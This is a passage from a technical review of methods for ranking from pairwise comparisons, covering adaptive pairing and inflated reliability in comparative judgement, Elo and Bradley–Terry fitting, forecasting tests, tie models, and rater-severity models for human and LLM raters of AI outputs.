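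### Whether to keep a single score

The measured rates of cycles support keeping one score for leaderboards. Cycles are rare with capable judges, most seem to involve near-ties, and all seven tables of human votes have a clear overall winner. A single score also uses indirect evidence, which matters because most of the 90,951 pairs on a large leaderboard have few votes. Match-ups also matter less to someone choosing a chatbot, who only needs a model that answers well, than to a chess player who has to face a particular opponent.

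The case against a single score relies more on departures that stop short of a cycle. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that weak transitivity held 98% of the time with JEV, but strong transitivity only 80% of the time. Such departures make the choice of opponents matter. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by win rate against one fixed opponent, then repeated this with each model as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, after a correction for answer length. Part of that gain may come from having more comparisons, but it suggests that an even schedule fixes much of the problem while keeping the single score.

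Reward models are less protected against cycles, because nobody ensures that every answer to a prompt is compared with every other. If the best few answers form a cycle, which one gets the highest reward depends on which pairs were labelled, and training then favours that answer.

A low cycle rate also doesn't mean that people agree. If 60% of users always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one, there is no cycle, and a single score predicts the overall vote perfectly. But a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer will disappoint the same 40% every time. A Nash equilibrium would select the same answer, since the brief answer is a Condorcet winner. Serving both groups requires knowing which group each user belongs to and scoring answers separately for each group.

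## Simulations: adaptive pairing and the order of matches

The choice of pairs can distort scores even when there are no cycles and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. This is rarely visible in real data, because nobody knows the true scores. In a simulation, a researcher sets the true scores, generates random results from them, and checks how closely a method recovers them. Some of the clearest examples come from school examinations, where a popular way of choosing pairs inflated the figure that examiners used to judge its reliability.

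### Comparative judgement in schools

In comparative judgement, examiners choose the better of two pieces of pupils' work instead of marking each against a list of criteria. A Bradley–Terry fit turns their choices into a scale. Differences in examiners' severity cancel out, because a strict examiner and a lenient one can disagree about whether either piece is good and still agree on which is better.

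*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a 2009 trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, about 5% of the possible pairs. The first round paired portfolios at random. The next three paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as Swiss chess tournaments do. After that, the software re-estimated the scores each round and paired portfolios about 0.67 apart in log-odds, so that the stronger one should win about two times in three. A pair this close gives 90% as much information as an even match.

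The usual measure of success is scale separation reliability (SSR), which test designers took over from the Rasch model:

SSR = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores)

The SSR is meant to be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. In the Goldsmiths trial, the standard deviation of the scores was 4.45 times their typical standard error, so the SSR was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95, which is very high for school examinations.

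### How pairing by results inflates reliability

Suppose 100 essays are equally good and the examiners choose at random. After one round, 50 essays have a win and 50 have a loss. Swiss rules then pair winners with winners and losers with losers, so after two rounds the two halves have been compared only in the first round, when the winners won every comparison. This violates Ford's condition, so maximum likelihood puts the halves infinitely far apart, although the essays are equally good. If the second round had been paired at random, about 25 of its 50 pairs would have matched a first-round winner with a first-round loser, and the losers would have won about half of those.

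Later Swiss rounds pair some essays from the two halves, but essays with very different records are still seldom compared. A lucky essay is mostly compared with other lucky essays. If it wins half of those comparisons, its score stays high, because the model gives a high score to an essay with an even record against high-scoring opponents. The scores spread too widely, and the extra spread raises SSR as if it reflected real differences in quality.

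Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, reported simulations from Cambridge Assessment, an English examining organization. SSR exceeded 0.8 with entirely random data, for which the correct value is zero.

Alastair Pollitt, who developed the adaptive method, replied that the simulations did not resemble real examinations. He based the spread of quality in his own simulations on earlier adaptive studies. Bramley and a colleague, Sylvia Vitello, objected that this was circular, since the spread in those studies was itself in dispute.

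Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then compared adaptive with non-adaptive judging of 150 real English essays from GCSE, the examination that pupils in England take at 16. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay, and 16 others judged random pairs of the same essays, with about 13. Some examiners also compared nearly every pair in a subset of 20 essays, which gave a measure of how far the adaptive scale had stretched. In the final published analysis, the adaptive SSR was 0.97 before correction for the stretching and 0.84 after it, compared with 0.72 for the random pairs.

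After the correction, reliability is still higher for adaptive pairing, although different examiners did the two exercises. But the scale from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for different ones, so the higher reliability brought no visible gain in accuracy.

A more direct check is to have two teams judge the same work separately. If an SSR of 0.95 were right, and the teams applied the same standards, their scores should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell reports that essays for the International Baccalaureate had an SSR of 0.95 but a correlation of only 0.64. Two mathematics studies found much closer agreement, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and SSRs of about 0.9. Across 26 assessments, Verhavert found in *Scale Separation Reliability* that SSR closely matched the agreement between halves of the judging panel. Kinnear,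 Jones and Davies (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. So SSR can be a fair guide in general but still mislead in a particular adaptive study.

### A compromise, and whether it is worth having

The company behind the adaptive software accepted the criticism. Its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, simulated 40 rounds of judging 100 items, repeating each combination of settings 40 times. Reliability was inflated most in the first ten rounds and with inconsistent judges. With consistent judges, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 log-odds between paired items, instead of 0.67, with at least 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5 or 12 for a gap of 2.5. According to Kimbell, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds would remove the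 inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile.

The arithmetic partly supports this doubt. A comparison across a gap of 1.5 yields 60% of the information of an even match, and one across a gap of 2.5 yields only 28%. If true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs average about 50%. Pairing at the recommended gaps therefore loses most or all of the advantage over random pairing. Rangel-Smith and Lynch also simulated expert judges, for whom the standard deviation was 6.6. Random pairs then average only 17%, because most of them have a predictable result, and choosing closer pairs saves many comparisons.

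### Correcting stretched scores

Another option is to keep the close pairs and correct the estimates. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) point out in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that the same results give the same Bradley–Terry scores, however the pairs were chosen. Adaptive pairing does its harm before the scores are calculated, by making misleading sets of results more likely.

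The simulations ran 20 rounds of judging with 100 items, a thousand times for each combination of a pairing rule and a distribution of true scores. With random pairs, all four penalties worked well. With Swiss pairs, strong items still scored too high and weak items too low under all four, but pseudo-games between every pair of items came closest to the true scores. Each item received 0.3 invented wins and 0.3 invented losses in total, spread over its 99 opponents. These games seem to help because they include the matches between strong and weak items that Swiss pairing avoids, and an even result in those matches pulls distant scores together.

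Hamilton and Tawn then refitted Vitello and Bramley's essays. The table gives the standard deviation of the essays' estimated scores.

| Method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | not available | 1.52 |
| Firth's correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Phantom player (0.25 wins and losses) | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Pseudo-games (0.3 wins and losses) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
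| Pseudo-games (0.5 wins and losses) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the adaptive scores were three times as spread out as the scores from all the judgements combined. Their SSR was also higher, even though the combined data had more than twice as many judgements per essay. Firth's correction, which works well with random pairs, hardly helped. The stronger pseudo-games brought the spread of the adaptive scores close to that of the combined data but compressed the scores from random pairs, so no single setting suits every schedule.

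Their preferred remedy is to simulate the pairing rule as well. The analyst fits scores to the real results, treats them as true, and reruns the whole tournament many times, letting each simulated result determine the next pairs. The analyst then estimates the original distortion as the average amount by which the reruns stretch the scores, and subtracts it. With 40 reruns per tournament, this almost eliminated the bias. The method requires the exact pairing rule, so Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the essays, for which the details of the adaptive algorithm were unavailable. For the same reason, outside analysts cannot apply it to an AI leaderboard that publishes its votes but not its pairing rule.

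### How Arena chose its pairs

Arena originally used an adaptive rule of a different kind. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, the probability of drawing a pair of models is proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and V is the estimated variance of its result. This is roughly how much one more vote would shrink the pair's error bar. For equal V, a pair with 25 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 100. The rule mostly fills in pairs with few votes, whereas Swiss pairing looks for items with similar records.

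Arena's rule also gives every pair some chance of being drawn, so Arena can weight votes by the inverse of that chance. Under strict Swiss pairing, many pairs cannot be drawn in a given round, and weighting cannot make up for those missing comparisons.

The adaptive rule saved more votes when estimating win rates than when estimating scores. Chiang and colleagues found that estimating the win rates of individual pairs to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 6,800 with random pairs, or 35% fewer. Estimating the models' scores took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200, only 5% fewer. A smaller saving is expected for scores because they also draw on indirect comparisons, so having few votes for one pair reduces their precision less.

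Pairing models by closeness would not improve the scores much either. If ratings were spread evenly over the range in Arena's recent table, from 953 to 1,526, random pairs would give 73% as much information as pairs of equally rated models. The case for adaptive pairing is stronger when only the top places matter. Arena's 9.2 million votes would come to about 100 per pair if they were spread evenly over all pairs, and votes between two weak models reveal little about which of the leaders is better.

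### Tournaments with LLM judges

Adaptive pairing is more attractive with LLM judges, because the developer pays for every comparison. Comparing every pair of 1,000 answers takes 499,500 judgements, while ten Swiss rounds take 5,000. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* reports a similar saving in simulations, where an adaptive design gave much the same quality estimates as comparing all pairs. But random pairing also needs far fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs, so it is fairer to test adaptive pairing against random pairing with the same number of comparisons.

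The trouble in schools also arose at about ten or twenty comparisons per answer. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of having LLMs judge papers, including Elo and Swiss tournaments. Comparisons looked attractive because a single direct rating was unreliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.42 between repeated runs. At a fixed threshold for acceptance, Elo classified 64% of papers correctly and direct rating 42%, although rejecting every paper would have been correct for 60%. The researchers checked the Elo ratings by comparing results from two numbers of comparisons per paper, but they had no equivalent check for the Swiss tournament, so its reliability remains unknown.

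Developers can run Bramley's test with little effort. They keep the pairing rule and the fitting software but replace each of the judge's verdicts with a coin flip. If the software still reports a reliability well above zero, that reliability is inflated. Developers can also leave some randomly chosen pairs out of the fit and check whether the scores predict the judge's verdicts on them.

Mixing random pairs into the schedule also helps. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores fitted with a prior converge to the true ones under adaptive pairing, provided that every pair keeps a positive share of the comparisons in the long run. Choosing a pair at random a small fraction of the time can ensure this. But the guarantee is for an unlimited number of comparisons. If a tenth of 10,000 comparisons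 are random, they can cover at most 0.2% of the pairs among 1,000 answers.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also propose a replacement for SSR. It is one minus the ratio of the scores' average remaining variance to the variance of their best estimates. The prior has already pulled those estimates together, which makes it harder to inflate the figure by spreading them out. In their simulations, the figure rose with the accuracy of the ranking. One of their pairing rules selects the comparison expected to raise this kind of figure most, and it produced the best rankings when judgements were very noisy. Anyone using that rule should check reliability another way, because the rule chooses comparisons to maximize the figure.

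### Match order and step size in Elo ratings

Elo ratings depend on the order of games even if the pairs are fixed in advance. Suppose A and B start level and each win five of their ten games, with K at 32. If A wins the first five and loses the last five, A finishes 50 points behind. In the reverse order, A finishes 50 points ahead. With K at 4, A and B finish only about one point apart in either order.

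A small step size, K, also causes errors because ratings adjust slowly. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 games against B, with the losses spread evenly through the record. The true gap should be about 191 points, but if both players start level and K is 4, their ratings end up only about 120 apart. A large K closes the gap faster, but the ratings then fluctuate more. Against equal opponents with exactly known ratings, a player's rating keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 53 points when K is 32 and 19 points when K is 4, however many games they play.

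In 2023, when Elo was a common way to rank language models, Boubdir and colleagues simulated votes with fixed win probabilities in *Elo Uncovered* and processed the same votes in many different orders. Ratings from a single order were unstable when the two models were nearly equal, and they also depended on the choice of K. *Elo Uncovered* recommends averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders. Averaging removes the effect of order but not the effect of K, because when K is small, nearly every order leaves the ratings too close together.

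Fitting all the results at once removes both problems. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the results, so their order doesn't affect the scores. If A and B win five times each, they get equal scores. Ignoring the order loses no information when the checkpoint is fixed. There is also no step size to choose. After 10,000 votes against the same equal opponents, the standard error is 3.5 points, and it keeps shrinking with more votes.

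Refitting cannot undo the effect of match order on an adaptive schedule. An early lucky win still changes which opponents a model meets next, and those comparisons stay in the data.

### What the simulated judges leave out

Bramley and Pollitt disagreed about simulations because they assumed different spreads of quality, and only studies of real essays moved the argument forward. Assumptions about judges matter just as much. In most of these simulations, every judgement is an independent draw based on fixed true scores, with no position bias or cycles, and all judges are equally careful.

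Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the outcomes with coin flips and found little effect on the ranking at moderate noise. Coin flips are a mild kind of error because they don't favour either answer. If an LLM judge instead automatically picks the longer answer in 30% of comparisons and judges the rest fairly, the longer of two equally good answers wins 65% of the time, which gives it a false lead of 108 Elo points.

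## Forecasting tests: which methods predict unseen comparisons

Real results can answer some questions that simulations leave open. An analyst can test a scoring method without knowing the true scores by hiding some of the results, fitting scores to the rest, and checking how well those scores predict the hidden results.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of matches that the favourite wins, but it doesn't reflect how confident the forecasts were. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their matches. One forecaster always gives A a 60% chance and another always gives A 90%, yet both have an accuracy of 60%. Log loss does reflect confidence. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result, averaged over all matches. It is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 0.98 for the second, which is worse than the 0.69 for someone who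 always says 50%. Squared error, the average of (forecast − result)², penalises overconfidence less. It can't exceed 1, whereas log loss is infinite if the forecaster gave the actual result no chance.

A forecaster is well calibrated if players given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If the two players in each match are listed in random order, a forecast of 50% for every match is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict who will win.

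When two models are closely matched, even the best forecast barely beats chance. If the seven-point gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026 was real, a perfect forecast of their direct comparisons would beat a constant 50% forecast by only 0.0002 in log loss, and confirming that gain would take about 38,000 votes. Forecasting tests are therefore more useful for evaluating a whole ranking than for deciding which model belongs at the top.

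What the test measures also depends on which results the analyst hides. Hiding a random tenth of the votes mostly tests predictions for pairs that have already met, and the same voter's habits can affect both the hidden and the remaining votes. Hiding every match between certain pairs tests whether scores can predict new match-ups. Hiding the latest months of results is closest to real forecasting, because players and voters change.

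### The chess contests

In 2010 Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, invited the public to predict the results of chess games more accurately than the Elo rating system. According to *elo vs the rest of the world at the halfway mark*, an article on Chess.com, Elo's formula came from theory, at a time when there were no large game databases and little computing power. Contestants received the results of about 65,000 games among roughly 8,000 players and had to predict about 8,000 games from the next five months.

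Sismanis (2010), in *How I won the "Chess Ratings — Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition*, describes the winning system, Elo++. Like Elo, it gives each player one rating, r:

expected result for White = σ(r(White) + 0.2 − r(Black))

The 0.2 is the advantage of moving first, worth about 35 Elo points, or an expected result of 55% between equals. Elo++ then chooses the ratings that minimize

sum of w × (expected result − actual result)² + 0.77 × sum of (r − a)²

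The weight w makes old games count for less. A game from month 50 of the 100-month record counts a quarter as much as one from the last month. The second sum pulls each rating toward a, the weighted average rating of that player's opponents. Strong players mostly enter strong tournaments, so a player's opponents indicate how strong the player is even before the results are known. Sismanis considers this pull toward opponents' ratings the main difference between Elo++ and the other entries.

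Elo++ had a lower error on the hidden games (0.694) than Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and the other systems tried. The contest combined each player's errors over a month before squaring them, so this figure isn't comparable with an error for single games and doesn't measure how many more games Elo++ predicted correctly. During the contest, Kaggle showed entrants their error on a fifth of the hidden games, and many entries that led on those games had overfit and did poorly on the rest.

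Deloitte sponsored a second contest in 2011, held with FIDE, the World Chess Federation. The contest scored predictions with a form of log loss, and Tim Salimans won with a Bayesian system.

Elo++ differs from an ordinary fit by discounting old results and by treating the strength of a player's opponents as evidence of the player's own strength. Both features are of little use to Arena. Discounting old votes for a fixed checkpoint makes sense only if the voters or prompts have changed. Models on Arena don't choose opponents of similar strength, so the average strength of a model's opponents is weak evidence of its own. Opponents in a Swiss tournament do have similar records, but only because earlier results determined the pairs, so using opponents as further evidence would partly count those results twice.

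### Letting the data choose the curve

Elo, Glicko and Bradley–Terry all assume that a logistic curve relates score difference to win probability. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one score per player but learns the curve from the results. The method first fits ordinary Bradley–Terry scores and sorts the pairs by score difference. It then finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the difference grows. For example, if two neighbouring pairs have score differences of 0.5 and 0.6 but win rates of 70% and 60%, the curve would fall between them, so the method assigns both 65%. Straight lines join the resulting values. The method can then refit the scores to the new curve and repeat.

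Yamasaki tested the model on English football, American baseball and men's professional tennis, hiding all matches between some pairs of competitors. The tennis data, from the 2025 ATP tour, were the sparsest, with 457 players and results for 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs. The learned curve reduced squared error in football and baseball mainly when the model had seen few of the pairs, but it helped over a wider range in tennis. In simulations, one update of the curve was usually best, and further updates tended to overfit.

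This is only weak evidence against the logistic curve. Yamasaki attributes the gains on small samples to overfitting by ordinary Bradley–Terry, which had no prior in these tests. A ridge penalty or a phantom player might have produced similar gains. The tennis result may reflect a different curve, but Yamasaki notes that this is hard to verify with real data. The learned curve can also give a result zero probability, which makes log loss unusable.

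### Four methods on AI comparisons

*Ranking Unraveled*, by Daynauth and colleagues, compares Elo, Glicko, Bradley–Terry and a Markov chain on votes about AI models. In the Markov chain, a walker moves from model to model. At each step, it picks a random match involving its current model and has an 80% chance of moving to the winner, or staying put if the current model won. Models rank higher the more time the walker spends on them.

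Daynauth and colleagues judged the methods by how well they predict hidden matches and preserve majority preferences, and by how sensitive they are to their settings. They used two datasets. The Arena extract has 57 models and 244,978 comparisons, with 954 to 30,416 per model. SLAM, a controlled evaluation of answers to specialist questions, has 11 models and 2,858 comparisons, with 501 to 529 per model. For the forecasting test, they fitted each method to three-quarters of the data and predicted the rest.

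| Method | Forecast score, Arena | Forecast score, SLAM | Majority chains kept, Arena | Majority chains kept, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68% | 53% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 57% | 53% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77% | 57% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51% | 52% |

On SLAM, where every model had a similar number of matches, the forecasts were almost equally good. The four rankings also correlated at 0.91 or higher with simple win rates.

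The Arena scores are harder to interpret because the forecast score is an F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the predicted and actual numbers of wins for each pair. If a model wins 60 of 100 matches and the forecast is 50, the score is 2 × 50/(50 + 60), or 0.91. The score for its opponent, which wins 40, is 0.89. So a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% would average 0.90 on pairs that split 60–40. Unlike with log loss, the most accurate probabilities do not reliably get the best score.

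Daynauth and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry did badly because it overestimates strong models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a maximum-likelihood fit gives every model as many expected wins as it had in the training data, so it can overestimate a model against particular opponents but not across all its matches in that data. A missing prior can't easily explain the gap either, because a moderate prior would barely change scores based on hundreds of matches. The treatment of ties or another implementation detail may be responsible.

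Despite Elo's high score, Daynauth and colleagues advise against using it for AI models. Its forecasts varied the most when they changed its step size, and its rankings were still unstable after averaging over 1,000 match orders, ten times the minimum that *Elo Uncovered* recommends. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others. The case for Glicko is weak if the models are fixed, since a leaderboard can then refit all its scores with a prior instead.

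### Three ways to handle a tie

About a fifth of Arena votes are ties. An analyst can count each tie as half a win for each side or use one of two models that give ties their own probability.

In 1967 Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge declares a winner only if one item seems better by more than some threshold. With g for an item's strength and κ for a number that grows with the threshold,

P(A wins) = g(A) / (g(A) + κ × g(B))

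and B's chance has the same form. The remaining probability belongs to a tie. If κ is 1, there are no ties and the formula is Bradley–Terry's.

In 1970 Davidson added a term for ties to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = g(A) / (g(A) + g(B) + ν√(g(A)g(B)))

P(tie) = ν√(g(A)g(B)) / (g(A) + g(B) + ν√(g(A)g(B)))

Here the odds of a win against a loss are always g(A) to g(B), whatever the value of ν. Both models make ties less likely as the gap in strength grows. Suppose 20% of comparisons between equal items are ties, which requires a κ of 1.5 or a ν of 0.5. If A is three times as strong as B, the predictions are:

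| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Davidson | 62% | 18% | 21% |

Fitting Davidson's model makes each item's expected points equal its actual points, with one point for a win and half for a tie. So if every pair has met equally often, the model gives the same order as counting half-wins. The gaps differ, however, because a Bradley–Terry fit to half-wins puts items closer together when ties are more common, even if the preferences in decisive votes don't change. In the example, A earns 71% of the points under Davidson's model. The half-win fit would put A 152 Elo points ahead, although odds of 3 to 1 in decisive votes correspond to 191. If 60% of votes were ties and A still won three-quarters of the others, the half-win lead would be only 70 Elo points.

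### Tie models tested on Arena votes

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Ameli and colleagues, tests these models on 1.37 million Arena votes for 129 AI models. A single tie parameter fitted poorly because pairs with the same gap in strength can have very different tie rates. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each AI model tie factors, extra numbers that together determine a separate tie parameter for every pair.

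With 20 factors per AI model, the typical error in the number of ties per pair fell from 104 to 17 under Rao–Kupper. Ameli and colleagues describe an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but that refers to how closely the fit reproduces each AI model's overall results. These figures all come from the votes used to fit the statistical model. The next table shows two error measures, for which lower is better, on a tenth of the votes held out from fitting. The count error gives more weight to pairs with many votes, while the divergence between predicted and observed shares weights all pairs equally.

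| Model | Tie parameters | Count error | Divergence (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, original | 1 | 52.8 | 3.16 |
| Rao–Kupper, 10 factors | 1,290 | 32.7 | 3.17 |
| Rao–Kupper, 20 factors | 2,580 | 53.0 | 4.14 |
| Davidson, original | 1 | 54.3 | 3.28 |
| Davidson, 1 factor | 129 | 37.8 | 2.76 |
| Davidson, 10 factors | 1,290 | 34.2 | 2.95 |
| Davidson, 20 factors | 2,580 | 59.1 | 3.42 |

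Ten factors cut Rao–Kupper's count error by 38% but left its divergence unchanged. Twenty factors removed the gain, which isn't surprising with 2,580 tie parameters for only 3,455 pairs. Davidson's model with one factor per AI model seems the best compromise because it has the lowest divergence in the table and achieves most of the reduction in count error.

Both versions of the Rao–Kupper model predict a single vote only slightly better than guessing from the overall shares of wins, losses and ties. Guessing gives a log loss of about 1.05. On the votes used for fitting, the original model lowers this to 1.0095, and the version with 20 tie factors lowers it only to 1.0050.

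Ameli and colleagues also allowed correlations between AI models, as Thurstone's general model does. If two AI models tend to do well on the same prompts, the difference between their answers varies less, so a small lead in average quality produces more consistent wins. This can break strong stochastic transitivity, although the AI model with the higher average still wins more often, so there are no cycles. Allowing correlations did little to improve the forecasts. With ten tie factors, it reduced Rao–Kupper's count error from 32.7 to 32.0 and slightly increased its divergence. Correlations affected the rankings more than the tie factors did, but all 30 versions of the statistical models gave similar rankings, and the top places were stable.

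### Ties that become more common with strength

Davidson's model implies that two beginners draw as often as two grandmasters. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, found otherwise in 19,453 games between chess masters. Draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, even after allowing for the gap between them. Glickman therefore replaced Davidson's tie term with

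e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁) × average score of the two players)

When β₁ is zero, this is Davidson's term, and β₀ is the logarithm of ν. When β₁ is positive, draws become more likely as both players get stronger.

In 24,888 games from the US Chess Open, β₁ was 0.12. Without a first-move advantage, two players rated 1,500 would draw 24% of the time. For two equal players about 350 points stronger, Glickman gives 49%, but putting the estimates into the formula gives 28%. The new model fitted much better than versions with a constant draw rate, according to a criterion that penalizes complexity, though this comparison did not use hidden games. The evidence that the first-move advantage also grows with strength is weaker, and *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) finds Glickman's chart for an order effect unconvincing.

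In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers, about 95% of games between top players are draws. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, Glickman (2025) turned the tie model into a rating system for the ICCF and tuned it on 392,658 games. Glickman ran the system through 20 three-month periods and chose the settings that best predicted results in the next five. With those settings, the predicted draw rate was 42% for two players rated 1,500 and 95% for two rated 2,500.

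The ICCF did not adopt those settings, because they put many strong players above 3,000 and made top ratings barely move after a draw. The settings it chose imply draw rates of 60% and 80%. It also voted against an allowance for the first move, although the data supported one. In 5,149 later games that had a winner, the adopted system had favoured the winner about 85% of the time. Glickman did not compare the system's forecasts with Elo's on the same games, so it's unclear how much the tie model helped.

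In the fit, the model also counts a draw as (1 + β₁)/2 points instead of half a point, which is 0.79 with the best-predicting settings. Two equal players who drew would both gain rating. Glickman set the value back to exactly half a point in the ICCF system.

If strong AI models tie more often because both answers are good, counting each tie as half a win will understate the gaps between them. The best models could then appear to be converging on a leaderboard only because voters are choosing "tie" more often.

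### What "both are bad" adds

Arena voters might choose "tie" for two excellent answers and "both are bad" for two useless ones. If an analyst counts both votes as ties, the tie rate could be higher for pairs of strong models and pairs of weak models than for pairs of average ones. Glickman's formula can't represent that pattern, because its tie rate for equal models can only rise or only fall with strength.

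To keep "tie" and "both are bad" votes separate, one could adapt an idea that Glickman attributes to Hankin, who in 2020 proposed treating a draw as a third competitor in the match. The third competitor would be the voter's minimum standard, and a "both are bad" vote would count as a win for it. If its strength is b, the chance of that vote is b divided by the sum of b and Davidson's three terms. With a b of 0.25 and a ν of 0.5, two models of strength 1 would get "both are bad" in 9% of votes and "tie" in 18%. Two models of strength 4 would get 2% and 20%. Merging the two kinds of vote would hide this small rise in ordinary ties, because the combined rate falls from 27% to 22%.

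A fixed standard would also give the scale a meaningful zero, since raising every model's score would change the predictions. But if users began asking harder questions, they would choose "both are bad" more often and every model would seem to have got worse. The analyst would need to repeat some old prompts, or estimate how hard the prompts are, to distinguish harder questions from worse models.

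### Where sport and AI agree

Extra parameters are worth adding only up to a point. Sismanis kept one rating per chess player because more ratings would have made overfitting worse. On Arena, ten tie factors reduced the count error, but the error returned with twenty. The learned curve in Yamasaki's simulations usually needed only one update. In each case, a better fit to the training data was a poor guide to how many parameters or updates to use.

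The choice of method also matters less when most pairs have been compared, and about equally often. The four methods performed nearly the same on SLAM, and the learned curve improved predictions less in football and baseball once most pairs had met. Leaderboard designers may gain more from scheduling comparisons evenly than from adopting a new scoring method.

### Predicting votes and measuring quality

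A chess rating is supposed to predict the results of games. A vote between two AI answers is only evidence of which is better, and Daynauth and colleagues note that it can depend on the voter's background, expertise and understanding of the context. Learning these influences improves forecasts of votes, whether or not the influences are related to quality.

Suppose two answers are equally good but voters choose the one on the left 55% of the time, the same edge that Elo++ gives White in chess. Including this habit in the model improves its forecasts even though neither answer is better. It lowers the log loss by 0.005, slightly more than the 20 tie factors did on Arena's training votes.

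## Studies of human and AI raters

Some school examiners mark harshly, and others rarely use the top or bottom of the scale. Test designers estimate these habits from the marks themselves, to separate their effect from the quality of the work. In 2026 several researchers applied the same methods to the people and language models that rate AI outputs.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The Rasch model covers answers that are right or wrong. In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended it to marks on a scale, such as 1 to 5, from several raters and on several criteria. Linacre's many-facet Rasch model describes each step up the scale separately. If a rater gives one of two neighbouring marks, the log-odds that it is the higher one are

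quality of the work − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold of the step

Raters seldom give high marks on a criterion, such as accuracy or coherence, that has a high difficulty. The threshold allows for uneven steps between marks, since a rater may go from 3 to 4 easily but hesitate to give a 5. If the quality is 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both zero, a rater with a severity of zero chooses the higher mark 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 chooses it 50% of the time.

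Software fits all these values together, so the same mark counts for more if it comes from a harsh rater. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) also give each rater separate thresholds. Widely spaced thresholds indicate central tendency, a rater's habit of staying near the middle of the scale.

The model works only if raters share some of the work. Suppose one rater marks only system A's outputs, another marks only system B's, and B gets lower marks. Adding one to the second rater's severity, and one to the quality of everything that rater marked, leaves every prediction unchanged, so we can't tell from the marks whether the rater is harsh or the system is weak. The same problem arises with chess leagues that never play each other. Having three to five raters per output helps measure disagreement, but if separate teams mark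 separate batches, both teams still have to mark some of the same outputs.

### Correcting people's marks

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for its research on summarization. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to news summaries from 19 sources, which included AI models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The raters used seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality.

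At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept scores near the middle of the scale, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out that person's work for closer examination.

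The adjustment also changed the ranking of the sources, but severity probably explains little of the change. Most raters marked all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater lowered every source's average by about the same amount. One human-feedback model overtook a rival even in a simpler statistical model with no rater terms. The many-facet model changed the ranking further, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit it to each source separately because they could not estimate a joint version. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparing the sources requires an extra assumption about the raters' average severity. The study is good evidence that trained raters differ, but weaker evidence about which system wrote the best summaries.

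### How strict AI raters are

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, then had 12 language models mark 2,377 school essays, at least three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national examination, and 1,400 were in English.

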